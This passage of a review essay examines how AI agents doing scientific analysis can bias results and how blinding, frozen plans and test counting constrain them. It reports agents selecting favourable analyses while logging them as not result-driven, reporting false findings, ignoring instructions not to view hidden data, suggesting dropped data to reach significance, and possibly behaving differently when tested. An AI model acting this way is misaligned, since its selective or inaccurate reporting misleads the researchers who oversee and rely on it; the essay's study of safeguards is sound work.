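When *a*₁ and *a*₀ are equal, the result did not affect the choice and the p-value stays the same. In the restaurant data, GPT-6-Luna repeated its analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsets and 7.2% of the others, so the correction raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated job programme, the correction reduced the rate of false findings from 98% to about 5%. It typically multiplied the p-value by 19, so a reported 0.003 would become 0.057.

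The correction takes a lot of computation, with 640 restarts for each analysis in the simulated trials, and it makes the test less likely to detect a real effect. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the programme a real effect on employment, the corrected test detected it 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. The method also assumes that the agent accurately describes the analysis it ran, and that nobody rewrote the prompt after seeing a result. It gives no estimate if the agent never repeats its choice, which happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials.

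The agents' own accounts did not reliably show how much they had selected. In a test on the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes, described this in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", and then reported the outcome with the clearest estimate. In restarts, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the p-value was at least as low as the original. On the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with its most compelling result, and there was no sign of selection in restarts. But the same model reported a significant finding in 74% of the trials in which the job programme had no effect.

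## Physics analyses that AI agents have run under blinding

The agents that studied immigration, stock returns and job programmes could see each result before they chose their next step. In 2026 a group of physicists, mostly at MIT, built a system called Just Furnish Context (JFC), whose agents must plan and test an analysis before they may look at the data that contain the answer. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and six analyses it produced from public data. Five used data from ALEPH, a detector on CERN's Large Electron-Positron collider (LEP), which shut down in 2000. The sixth used CMS data from 2012.

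### From the prompt to the human gate

A person starts each analysis with a short prompt, and Claude Code does the rest with the Opus 4.8 model. A coordinating agent hands out the work to other agents, which start with no memory of earlier ones and receive only the documents they need. The analysis then goes through these steps:

1. An agent reads published analyses, lists the likely backgrounds, proposes cuts and names the region of the data to hide.
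2. It explores the data, writes the selection code and tests its background estimates outside the hidden region.
3. It builds the statistical model and fits it to an Asimov dataset.
4. It runs the whole analysis on a random 10% of the hidden region and drafts a full report.
5. The software halts until a person approves the unblinding, asks for changes or stops the analysis.
6. After approval, the agent runs the analysis on all the data.

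An *Asimov dataset* is a simulated sample in which every count equals its expected value, with no random scatter. If the model predicts 25 background events and 10 signal events in part of a plot, the Asimov dataset has exactly 35 there. A fit to it returns the signal the agent put in, and the fit's uncertainty shows how precise the real measurement should be. The agent can therefore improve its expected sensitivity without using real events. But a fit to an Asimov dataset can't show that the background model is wrong, because the model produced the dataset.

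The 10% sample serves the same purpose as IceCube's burn sample. The software draws it with a fixed random seed, so the agent gets the same tenth every time. If it drew a new tenth for each run, an agent that repeated the step often enough would eventually see most of the data.

Before the halt, the agents fill in a checklist with seven items:

- The background model passes its tests in every validation region.
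- The agent has evaluated the systematic uncertainties, and the fit is stable.
- The expected results make physical sense.
- The fit recovers fake signals that the agent has added.
- The 10% sample shows nothing strange.
- The AI reviewers have no serious objections left.
- The draft report is ready to publish apart from the final numbers.

Several AI reviewers read the analysis as it proceeds. One acts as an outside referee, seeing only the prompt and the document under review, without the framework's methods or checklists. Another goes through the methods and conventions line by line. A third runs automatic checks on the plots and numbers, looking for impossible values such as negative event counts, and the agent that weighs the reviews is not allowed to downgrade the problems these checks find. All the reviewers run on Opus 4.8, as the analyst does, so they may miss the same errors.

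The person who decides whether to unblind the data gets a summary of the report, the completed checklist, the reviewers' verdict and the main results from the 10% sample. After approval, the line-by-line reviewer and the plot checker give the full result a lighter review. Each analysis took about ten hours on a subscription that costs about $200 a month.

The agents have a standing rule to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved". Moreno and colleagues describe no lock on the files. They also report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context, such as explicit instructions not to set fixed font sizes in plots.

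### The Higgs result that moved from 0.34 to 1.20

The agent that analysed the CMS data looked for Higgs bosons that decay to two taus, which are heavy, short-lived relatives of the electron. Neutrinos carry off part of the energy, so the signal has no narrow peak. The agent trained a classifier on simulated events to score how much each event looked like a Higgs decay, then fitted the distribution of scores for 27,240 real events. The fit gives the *signal strength*, which is the measured rate of these decays divided by the rate the Standard Model predicts. A value of 1 matches the prediction, and 0 means that no Higgs bosons decay this way.

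The first fit to the unblinded data gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then changed how it handled the background from pairs of top quarks. In the first fit, it had taken the size of this background from simulation and let it vary by 35% either way, a figure that Moreno and colleagues call arbitrary. The agent had also measured the background in a control region, using events with jets from bottom quarks, which its main selection rejects, but it had not used that measurement in the fit. When it did, the background was 0.653 ± 0.078 times the simulated amount. With a smaller background, the fit attributed more events to the Higgs signal, and the signal strength rose to 1.20 ± 1.13. CMS had published 1.01 ± 0.41 for the same kind of decay.

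There is a good case that this was a legitimate repair. Physicists routinely measure a background in a control region, and a measurement is better than a guess of 35%. The agent had already made this measurement, so it was not choosing among several alternatives. Moreno and colleagues also disclose the first result, so readers can judge the change. The SPT cluster team did something similar when it applied a correction it had calculated but forgotten to use.

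The objection to it is that the agent went back to the background after seeing a low number. The guess of 35% had passed the AI reviewers, the checklist and a human. The agent questioned it only when the fit came out well below 1, the value that analysts of this decay expect. Oser's analyst, who finds a real bug because the first result looks strange, does the same. If the first fit had given 1.20, the agent might have left the guess in place.

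An experiment could help decide between these readings, because an agent can restart from the moment before unblinding. Researchers could give it false first results, some low and some close to 1, and count how often it goes back to the top-quark background. Moreno and colleagues ran the analysis only once with each model and did not try this.

The change was large for a blind analysis. It moved the result by 0.86, about three quarters of the error bar, whereas in the cosmology surveys no late change with a published size moved S8 by more than 0.3 sigma. It hardly matters for the physics, since 0.34 and 1.20 are both compatible with the Standard Model and with no signal.

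The signal strength moved about twice as far as a rough estimate suggests it should have, though. The uncertainty fell only from 1.20 to 1.13, which suggests that the loose assumption had contributed about 0.4 to it (√(1.20² − 1.13²)). The control region put the background one standard deviation, by the old uncertainty, below the simulated amount, so the signal strength should have shifted by roughly 0.4 too. The first fit may have pushed the background up, which would make the correction larger, or the agent may have changed something else at the same time. The code is public, so an outsider could check.

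The reviewers could have caught the mistake while the analysis was still blind, because the control region is outside the hidden region. But the checklist has no item on whether the fit includes the measurements from the control regions.

The agent may also have learned more from the 10% sample than it was supposed to. The agents' letter on this analysis splits the final uncertainty of 1.13 into a statistical part of 0.23 and a systematic part of 1.10. With a tenth of the data, only the statistical part would grow, to about 0.73, making the total about 1.3, only slightly more than with the full data. If so, the agent knew most of the answer before the human gate. But the letter's split may be wrong, because a separate breakdown in the paper puts the statistical part at 0.45 for a dataset about twice as large, which should have made it smaller. The paper doesn't give the signal strength that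 the 10% sample produced.

The agent's first test of whether the fit described the data was also faulty. It made every fit look nearly perfect, with a p-value of about 0.99. The agent later replaced it with the standard test, which gave 0.065, a narrow pass. If the faulty test was still in use at the 10% stage, the person at the gate would have read that the fit was good whatever the data looked like.

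The agents rebuilt the final model in CMS's own statistical software and got a signal strength of 1.17, compared with 1.19 from the original version when they calculated both the same way. This is a good check on the arithmetic, but the rebuilt model used the same inputs, so it would have reproduced the top-quark mistake.

Moreno and colleagues say that their prompts gave only the goal and the location of the data, but the Higgs prompt also named two CMS papers to follow, told the agent how large to make the uncertainty on one background, and asked for a baseline analysis and three further versions that fit different quantities. In a blind analysis, somebody has to choose the main version before seeing the results. They don't say when the agent chose the classifier.

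Moreno and colleagues also gave the same prompt and framework to a Codex agent running GPT-5.5 and to Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 and the Codex agent got values near or somewhat above 1, while Fable 5 got a value below zero, about one standard deviation from the prediction. All three used the same data, so the differences come from the agents' choices and not from chance in the collisions. One run per model is too few to tell whether the models differ or whether any one of them would vary this much from run to run.

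### Nine comparisons with published values

Moreno and colleagues compare nine of the agents' results with published measurements. The last column of the table below is the agent's error bar divided by the published one.

| Quantity | Published | Agent | Difference in sigma | Error bar, agent ÷ published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 | 13 |
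| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 | 3 |
| Peak rate of Z decays to hadrons (nanobarns) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 | 12 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 | 21 |
| Share of those decays that produce b quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 | 16 |
| Forward-backward asymmetry of b quarks | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 | 5 |
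| Weak mixing angle | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | +0.8 | 5 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Higgs-to-tau signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 3 |

Eight of the nine results agree with the published values within two sigma, but five have error bars at least 12 times as wide as the published ones, so agreement is a weak test of their accuracy. The agent's value for the strength of the strong force is 9.8% too low but still agrees because its uncertainty is 17%. Among the ALEPH results, the Z boson's width has the error bar closest in size to the published one, and its value is off by 3.4 sigma.

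In its report, the agent attributes that error to its event selection, which accepts a slightly different share of events at different collision energies. The width depends mainly on how much the rate drops away from the peak energy, so a small error in the rate there has a large effect on the width. The agent identified the likely cause but left the width uncorrected. Moreno and colleagues call this habit of diagnosing a problem without fixing it the most characteristic feature of the agents' work.

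The agent's failure to correct the width is weak evidence that it was not steering toward known answers. In the ALEPH analyses, the agents could search 575 of the experiment's papers, so they could have found the published values even though the software hid the results computed from the data. But the Higgs agent did fix its fault, and its result moved toward the expected value. Two cases can't show which behaviour is typical.

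In one analysis, the agent had no published value to aim for. It measured the Lund jet plane, a map of how the spray of particles from a quark splits into smaller branches, with each split placed according to its angle and sideways momentum. Physicists had measured it at the LHC but, as far as Moreno and colleagues know, never in electron-positron collisions. The agent found an average of 4.751 ± 0.224 splits in each half of an event. It had set its corrections and systematic uncertainties before unblinding and did not change them afterwards. It still had a rough expectation, because the simulation behind its corrections gives 4.815.

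In the first draft of that report, the agent claimed that the data ruled out the standard simulation programs "at high significance". An AI reviewer objected and traced the claim to an oversimplified treatment of uncertainties that affect many points at once, and the agent withdrew it. Blinding could not have prevented this mistake, because the agent made it while interpreting the result.

Moreno and colleagues do not offer any of these numbers as scientific results. They examined only the Higgs and Lund analyses closely and want others to reproduce everything before anyone relies on it. They warn that an analysis that looks right but contains a subtle error may be more dangerous than no analysis.

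### Agents that had the published answer

Other groups have let agents see the known result while working on particle physics. Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI*, used Claude Code and Codex to measure *thrust*, a measure of a collision's shape that is 1 if all the particles fly out along one line and about 0.5 if they spread evenly in all directions. The agents wrote all the code to analyze about 1.3 million ALEPH events from 1994. Physicists directed them step by step and had to approve the event selection, the correction for detector effects, the combination of uncertainties, the figures and the interpretation.

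The physicists gave the agents ALEPH's published 2004 thrust measurement at the start. The agents compared their event counts with it during the analysis, then compared their final distribution with it across 42 bins. The two distributions agreed well except in the highest bin. Badea and colleagues describe no blinding and did not need any, since they wanted to know whether agents could carry out a full measurement.

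Their account still shows where bias could enter. They write that correcting for photons emitted before the collision brought their result into good agreement with the published one. They were right to include this correction, since ALEPH had applied the same kind. But a team that adds corrections while watching the published curve will tend to stop when its result matches, which is the stopping bias Klein and Roodman describe. The correction for detector effects also leaves choices open, because the detector moves about two thirds of events out of their true bin. Running one more or one fewer round of this correction changes the result by less than 1% in 37 of the 42 bins, but by up to 6.6% near the edge.

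In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), Gao, Jiang and colleagues had ChatGPT and Codex repeat a published simulation study for the CEPC, a collider planned in China. The study tests whether pairs of Z bosons from Higgs decays would be entangled strongly enough to violate a Bell inequality, a limit that any classical explanation has to obey. The published results were available to the agent. The team told it not to use them as targets but did nothing to enforce this.

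Gao and colleagues call their work "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded". The agent had access to the published results, because its first task was to read the original paper and its source files to reconstruct the method. The team forbade the agent to rescale its results to match a known answer, and fixed the definitions, cuts and random seeds before the formal comparison. The agent's four values came within about 2% of the published ones, and the team changed nothing afterwards.

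Agreement to 2% shows that the agent could rebuild a long chain of simulation software, but not whether the published numbers influenced its work, since an agent that had looked at them would also have matched them. The final sample also reused the random seeds from the development stage, so Gao and colleagues say it is not an independent confirmation.

In the second half of the project, the team asked the agent why the simulated detector changed the Bell measurement, a question with no published answer. In an early sample of 1,000 events, a rule requiring muons to be well separated from other particles seemed to cause a large shift. The shift was smaller with 200,000 events and the final definition, but the rule was still the largest single cause.

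### Signals hidden from the contestants

Competition organisers can hide the answer more securely because they create the data. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) describes a challenge to find unknown particles in simulated collisions. Contestants developed their methods on a practice dataset and then applied them to "black boxes", datasets that each contained either an unknown anomaly or none. Only the organisers knew what was in each box, much like LIGO's injection team. Because a box could contain no anomaly, contestants who always reported one were at a disadvantage.

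In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues gave the LHC Olympics data to teams of agents built on OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5. According to Moreno and colleagues, the agents developed methods comparable to the best human ones and worked out sensible strategies without instructions. One such strategy is to train a classifier to tell events in a chosen mass range from events on either side of it. If the range contains only background, the two groups look the same, so any difference the classifier learns may point to a signal.

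However, the challenge was not blind for the agents in the way it was for the first contestants. Researchers had published studies of the data for years, and the models may have learned the solutions in training. A new black box that nobody had described publicly would be a better test.

A search of this kind can also create a false peak through *sculpting*, which CMS physicists guarded against by withholding the mass from their classifier. *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets agents a task on the LHC Olympics data and scores them both for finding the signal and for not sculpting the background. Eight models scored between 0.203 and 0.911. In the best run, the agent tested its method on samples with a weak signal and on samples with none, to check whether the method would report a particle that wasn't there.

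*Collider-Bench* (2026) tested six agents on ten tasks that involved reproducing parts of four published LHC searches in simulation. It scored them on how well they predicted the number of events in the signal regions. Most of the agents completed the tasks, but none reliably matched a physicist working with an AI system. The agents did noticeably better on small, well-defined parts of an analysis.

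These tasks involve no real data to unblind, but they show how much an agent has to decide for itself. The published descriptions of the four searches leave out details that affect the answer, so the agent has to make reasonable guesses. If it could see the result while guessing, it could favour guesses that gave the number it expected.

### Cosmology, gravitational waves and collaboration rules

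Cosmologists and gravitational-wave astronomers do not appear to have published a blind analysis run by agents, though they have some of the tools for one. *Smokescreen* (2026) describes a Python package that shifts a cosmological data vector using the method Muir and colleagues proposed, then encrypts the original. Its developers wrote it for the dark-energy collaboration of the Rubin Observatory's LSST survey, whose members need a common blinding method, but an agent could also work on the shifted data.

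In gravitational-wave astronomy, *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) compares two commercial coding agents that searched simulated data from the Einstein Telescope, a planned detector, for signals by matching it to predicted waveforms. It assesses how well they followed instructions, handled errors and kept logs, but the search was not blind. *gwBenchmarks* (2026) reports scores for 13 combinations of agent and model on precise calculations such as modelling the last vibrations of a merged black hole. Its organisers excluded two more combinations after integrity checks. Five agents independently chose the same interpolation method for those vibrations and got identical errors, so agreement between agents may not amount to independent checks.

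*Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that BESIII, an electron-positron experiment in Beijing, now uses an AI agent system called Dr. Sai to carry out full analyses from requests in ordinary language, with a success rate above 90%. That rate doesn't show whether the agents settled their cuts before they saw the results.

No large collaboration seems to have published a rule on whether an agent may see hidden data or take part in a decision to unblind. Moreno and colleagues urge collaborations to write protocols for reviewing agents' work. They suggest that people independently rebuild the key results, compare the agent's cuts with those in published analyses and test the code against outputs known to be correct. They think software can carry out and review an analysis, but that a human should decide when to unblind it.

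## What has to change when the analyst is a machine

Requiring a human to decide when to unblind protects a result only if the agent has not already seen it. A physicist who promises not to open a file has colleagues who might notice and a reputation to lose. An agent has neither, and the instruction not to look is one line in the long text it works from. Agents sometimes ignore such instructions, so the hidden data must be stored where the agent cannot read them.

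### Barriers in place of promises

The particle physicists who told AI agents not to look at an answer did not enforce the rule. Moreno and colleagues relied on a standing instruction, and Gao and colleagues say they imposed no technical barrier in their Monte Carlo study.

*Inside the Trap* (2026), a study of caching on the servers that run language models, used a partial barrier between its agents and the results. The agents predicted the outcomes of experiments from copies of the project files without the results. They were also told not to open the result folders, though the paper acknowledges that they could have. For some experiments, the researchers filed the predictions publicly before they submitted the jobs, so no results existed yet. This is the strongest protection, but it works only for new data. Notes and logs can leak a result as easily as data files. A second agent, which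 checked the work, had read project notes that mentioned one of the experiments, so the paper calls it independent but not blind.

Masking the signal region is the easiest method to adapt, because the key-holder's software can delete the hidden events from the files before the agent receives them.

A hidden offset needs more care. An agent normally writes its own fitting program, so the offset has to be in the data, as it was with the Muon g-2 clock and DESI's altered redshifts. The agent also must not have access to the blinding program, because it could use that program to find the offset.

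The agent's analysis eventually has to run on the true data, and a separate system can run it and return only an agreed set of numbers. Meta has built a similar system for its product experiments, though not for blinding. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses which procedures to run while fixed code calculates every number. The tools check each request first and reject, for example, dates outside the experiment. The same kind of check could reject any request that includes data from a signal region. Daley and colleagues warn that a narrow set of tools rules out some analyses, and a physicist investigating an odd background would soon run into that limit.

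### Answers the model remembers

The mass of the Z boson, 91.19 GeV, appears many times in a language model's training data, so masking does not hide it from the model. Physicists know this number too, but a model can reproduce far more published values than any physicist, and nobody can list which ones.

Analysts can try to disguise what the data are about. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) compared a model's rankings with names shown and with names hidden. Hiding the names changed 16% of the top 20 in a search for cancer drug targets and 35% of the top 20 in a ranking of company shares. With the names visible, the model favoured famous names over obscure ones with better data. The paper claims only that the comparison shows how much the model relied on memory, not that the blinded rankings are better.

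Hiding names is often not enough to stop a model from recalling data it has memorised. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) tested several disguises on a dataset that the models had clearly memorised. Hiding the name of the chemical property had no effect on recall, and transforming the values reduced recall only in weaker models. Recall fell to chance only when the researchers also disguised the structures of the molecules, and with 45 compounds they could not rule out a small leak. *JockeyBench* (2026), a test of forecasts for horse races, replaced field names with codes and gave the numbers a random scale, shift and sign. The paper acknowledges that an agent that had memorised the racing calendar could still identify the races.

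A full disguise would be hard in particle physics. To analyse muons, an agent needs to know which particles are muons and how they lose energy, and it can identify the experiment from the same information.

An offset protects better against a remembered answer, but it fails if it also shifts something well known. Suppose the key-holder multiplies every muon's momentum by a secret factor of 1.003 to hide the mass of a new particle. Z bosons that decay to two muons now appear at 91.46 GeV. An agent that remembers 91.19 can divide the two numbers to recover the factor, then correct the new particle's mass. The key-holder therefore has to check that the offset doesn't shift any familiar quantity in the data, or apply it only to the final quantity on a system the agent can't reach.

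Analysts can also be tested on simulated data whose true values differ from the real ones. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents with simulated CMS data. An agent receives one public dataset, the standard simulation and web access, and has at most 7.5 hours to write an analysis program. The organisers then freeze the program and run it offline on 10 to 40 further datasets, which they call sealed worlds. The quantities to be measured and the detector's response vary between worlds, so a program that hard-codes a Higgs mass of 125 GeV will be wrong in a world where the mass is 115 GeV.

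This arrangement would also suit real data, because a key-holder could run the frozen program without giving the agent access to the data. Novák and colleagues have tried this only on simulations.

An AI agent cannot have learned the result of newly recorded data from the literature, but it would still know the theoretical prediction and any earlier measurements, as the Muon g-2 physicists did. New data therefore need an offset too.

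### Planted signals and empty data

The Big Dog exercise occupied hundreds of people for six months. An AI agent can repeat a similar exercise hundreds of times, so researchers can measure how often it finds a planted signal and how often it reports one in data that contain none.

Detection rates and false-alarm rates are each misleading without the other. In Liu's simulated stock returns, Claude Opus 5.5 detected a weak real predictor at a rate 18 percentage points higher than a standard regression test, but it also raised more false alarms. Its apparent advantage came from accepting weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test until it raised false alarms as often as the agent, the agent's detection rate on fresh simulated data was 10 points lower than the test's, with an uncertainty range from 21 points lower to 2 points higher. When Liu calibrated the test on the agent's own samples, the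 agent's rate was 6 points higher, again within the uncertainty.

Blinding would not prevent all false alarms. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) examined cases where agents answered a firm yes although the data contained no effect. In most of them the agent misunderstood statistical significance, sometimes treating a high p-value as strong evidence, or tried several models and trusted the most significant one. Hiding the results can help with the second fault but not the first.

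Novák and colleagues also score the error bars. For each sealed world, the penalty compared with an expert's analysis is

ln(*σ*/*σ*ₑ) + (*z*² − 1)/2,

where *σ* is the agent's error bar, *σ*ₑ is the expert's, and *z* is the distance between the agent's result and the truth, in units of *σ*. If the agent's results scatter as much as the expert's, doubling the error bar costs 0.32 on average and halving it costs 0.81. An agent therefore can't score well by quoting an uncertainty so wide that it agrees with everything, as several of the ALEPH results did.

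A second term combines the results from all the worlds to find errors that they share. If each of 40 results is 0.3 error bars too high, no single one looks wrong, but their average is too high by 0.3 × √40, or 1.9, of its own error bars. Sealed worlds can reveal such an error, which comparisons within one blinded dataset cannot, but only if the organisers thought to simulate its cause. They probably would not have simulated OPERA's loose connector.

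On average over four tasks, Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the expert's score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. A score of 50% means roughly that the agent did as well as the expert would have with half the data.

Showing that an agent rarely raises false alarms takes many trials. If it raises none in 100 empty datasets, its true rate could still be 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the three-sigma level of about one in 700, researchers would need about 2,200 empty datasets without a single false alarm. Moreno and colleagues' system takes ten hours per analysis, so this test would require two and a half years of continuous running. A frozen program is much faster to test because the agent does not have to repeat its work, but the test misses false alarms that come from the agent adjusting its choices to the data.

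These rates also apply to real work only if the agent behaves the same way there as it does in tests. An agent that suspects a test might check more carefully than usual, or search for whatever the organisers planted. It might also dismiss a real signal as a plant, much as LIGO physicists were tempted to go back to bed because a signal might have been planted.

Artificial data can contain patterns that reveal they are artificial. Liu built some early samples by drawing repeatedly from a limited pool of past market movements, so the same sequences recurred. Some of the agents' forecasting models matched these sequences to predict the next return, and GPT-6.1 Terra submitted such models in 41 runs. The agent could have inferred from the repeats that the data were artificial, though its use of them does not show that it suspected a test. Liu based the main error rates on samples without these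 repeats.

Novák and colleagues gave their sealed worlds the same format as real data and removed every record of how they had made them. But the agents receive written rules for the evaluation, so the scores describe agents that know about the test. Salting real data at an unknown rate, as LUX and LZ did, would remove this difference between the test and a real analysis, because the agent could not be sure whether a given signal was real. None of these groups has tried salting with an agent.

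### A frozen plan, with code as the judge

Freezing is the physics practice that researchers have adapted furthest for agents. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain imaging studies in which a language model writes the analysis plan but does not decide what the results support. The plan names the effect and its expected direction, the datasets, the variables to correct for, the number of tests and the thresholds for success. Before anyone reads the outcome data, the software computes a *hash* of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Fixed scripts then run the analysis, and the model only writes the summary, which the software checks against the recorded numbers.

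A claim has to pass up to five checks, which Wei and colleagues call gates:

- The effect is still significant after a correction for every test the agent tried.
- The analysis corrects for any measured difference in hospital, scanner or software between the groups.
- The sample is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect.
- At least 60% of the reasonable alternative analyses agree.
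- The effect appears again, in the same direction, in every independent dataset set aside for the purpose.

To test the gates, Wei and colleagues made 150 claims with a deliberate flaw. In 42 of them, for example, the patients and the healthy people came mostly from different hospitals, so a difference between scanners could look like a sign of disease. The table shows how often each method accepted these flawed claims, 31 claims that published studies support, and 15 that they do not.

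| Method | Supported by the literature | Not supported | Deliberately flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule from an earlier system | 65% | 40% | 38% |
| Significance in every dataset | 52% | 13% | 28% |
| One GPT-5.5 judge | 55% | 20% | 29% |
| Three GPT-5.5 reviewers in different roles | 48% | 13% | 23% |
| CONFIRM, first two gates | 61% | 40% | 3% |
| CONFIRM, all five gates | 48% | 13% | 0% |

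The three reviewers acted as a biostatistician, a clinical neuroscientist and an expert on methods, and a claim needed the support of all three. They still accepted about four in five of the claims with mismatched hospitals, although the evidence they were given included the mismatch. Overall, they were not clearly better than a single judge at rejecting flawed claims. Giving the reviewers different roles did not remove a weakness they shared, which is a warning for systems like Moreno and colleagues', where the analyst and all its reviewers run on one model. Wei and colleagues did not test a panel of different models, which might do better.

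The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because each flawed claim breaks a rule that one of the gates enforces. A false claim caused by an unrecorded difference between hospitals would pass. Of the 15 real claims that the literature does not support, the five gates accepted two, the same number as the three reviewers and the simple significance test. Wei and colleagues state that passing the gates does not establish that a claim is biologically true.

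The gates are also strict. The full system withheld 59% of a larger set of 51 claims that the literature supports. Most of the withheld claims had failed to replicate in the second dataset, which could mean that the published effects are weak, the datasets are too small or the literature is wrong.

A hash shows that the plan did not change, but not what information the model already had when it wrote the plan. A model will predict that the hippocampus shrinks in Alzheimer's disease because that finding was in its training data. Freezing the plan therefore doesn't replace measures against remembered answers.

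### Counting the looks

Restarting an agent wipes its memory of a result, but the person running it remembers every result and can keep the one they like. If ten runs of an analysis scatter by half an error bar because the agent makes different reasonable choices each time, the highest result will on average be about 0.77 error bars above the mean. The limit on unblinding therefore has to apply to the dataset as a whole, and the key-holder has to count every run, including abandoned ones.

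Moreno and colleagues' system does not do this. If the human reviewer at the gate asks for changes, the agent revises its work, runs the 10% sample again and asks the reviewer again. The system caps the number of review rounds, but only to prevent endless loops.

Meta has already met this problem with an agent that helps staff interpret A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Daley and colleagues report that in a number of sessions the agent suggested ways to make a result significant, such as dropping unfavourable days. Some users asked it for any seven-day period with a significant result. An analyst's working hours used to limit such searches, but the agent answers in seconds. Meta now audits finished sessions for signs of this. Staff may search the data freely when looking for a fault, but Meta wants decisions to launch a product to rest on measures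 and a duration fixed beforehand. Daley and colleagues don't report how many cases the audit catches.

CONFIRM's count is stricter because it changes the threshold. The software uses the largest of three counts: tests declared in the plan, tests recorded in the agent's log and tests run by the scripts. If a plan for a single measurement declares one test but the log shows 20, the p-value must be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. If nobody recorded how the agent arrived at a claim, the claim fails.

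Wei and colleagues also let the model revise its plan when a claim fails. The software reports which gate the claim failed, and the model may propose up to five revised plans in each of three rounds. A revision can't change the question, the expected direction, the datasets or the thresholds, or drop a correction. Each revision adds to the count of tests, and one that passes is then tested on data that the search never used. In one case, the original plan had ignored which version of the software processed the scans, though the version was related to the participants' ages. Two revisions corrected for it and passed on the unused data. The validator rejected a third, which also restricted the sample to people over 65.

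Of the revisions tested on unused data, 17% held up, compared with 7% when the model learned only that its claim had failed. So most revisions that looked successful on the first data were still wrong or too weak to confirm. A physics agent could follow the same rule after unblinding. The agent that changed its top-quark background after a low Higgs result would have had to test the change on collisions it had not yet seen, which would have reduced the sensitivity somewhat.

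### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Researchers also use language models as instruments, for instance to sort thousands of texts into categories. They can reword the prompt until the categories give the result they want, and because the model is always available, a conventional preregistration can't show that they didn't try it first. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that nobody can use yet:

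1. Researchers develop the prompts and the analysis on current models.
2. They register the final version, along with precise rules for which future models qualify.
3. They wait for the first qualifying model to appear.
4. They run the registered analysis on it and report the result.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, when none should have been. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day was no more likely than the first to be the lower one. They tried 11 prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a setting as a successful manipulation if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

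The manipulation failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73% overall. The researchers also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. One of seven settings that had worked on the previous model still worked on Grok 4.20.

The threshold for the diaries is low, though. A fair coin gives 53 or more heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so some of the apparent manipulations were probably luck and might have disappeared on new diaries even with the old model. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold to catch small shifts, and they report that the protection holds over a range of thresholds, except very small ones.

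The method adds little delay. Someone who registered on a random day of the study period would have waited a median of 10 days for the next model. Waiting is not enough, though. Researchers also have to commit to their settings before they can search among them, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 settings.

Thomas and colleagues suggest building the protocol into autonomous research systems but have not tested this. For a physics agent, it would mean registering the prompt, the framework and the rules for unblinding, then giving the work to the next model. This would stop people from rewording the prompt until the agent produced the answer they wanted. It would not hide the data or the published values, and a newer model may have read more of the literature.

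Freezing an agent also means keeping the model itself unchanged, which its users don't always control. Liu tested two OpenAI models whose names carry no version date, so OpenAI could have changed them during the experiment. Liu reran the original condition as a check and got similar rates. A frozen program avoids this problem because it can run years later without the model that wrote it.
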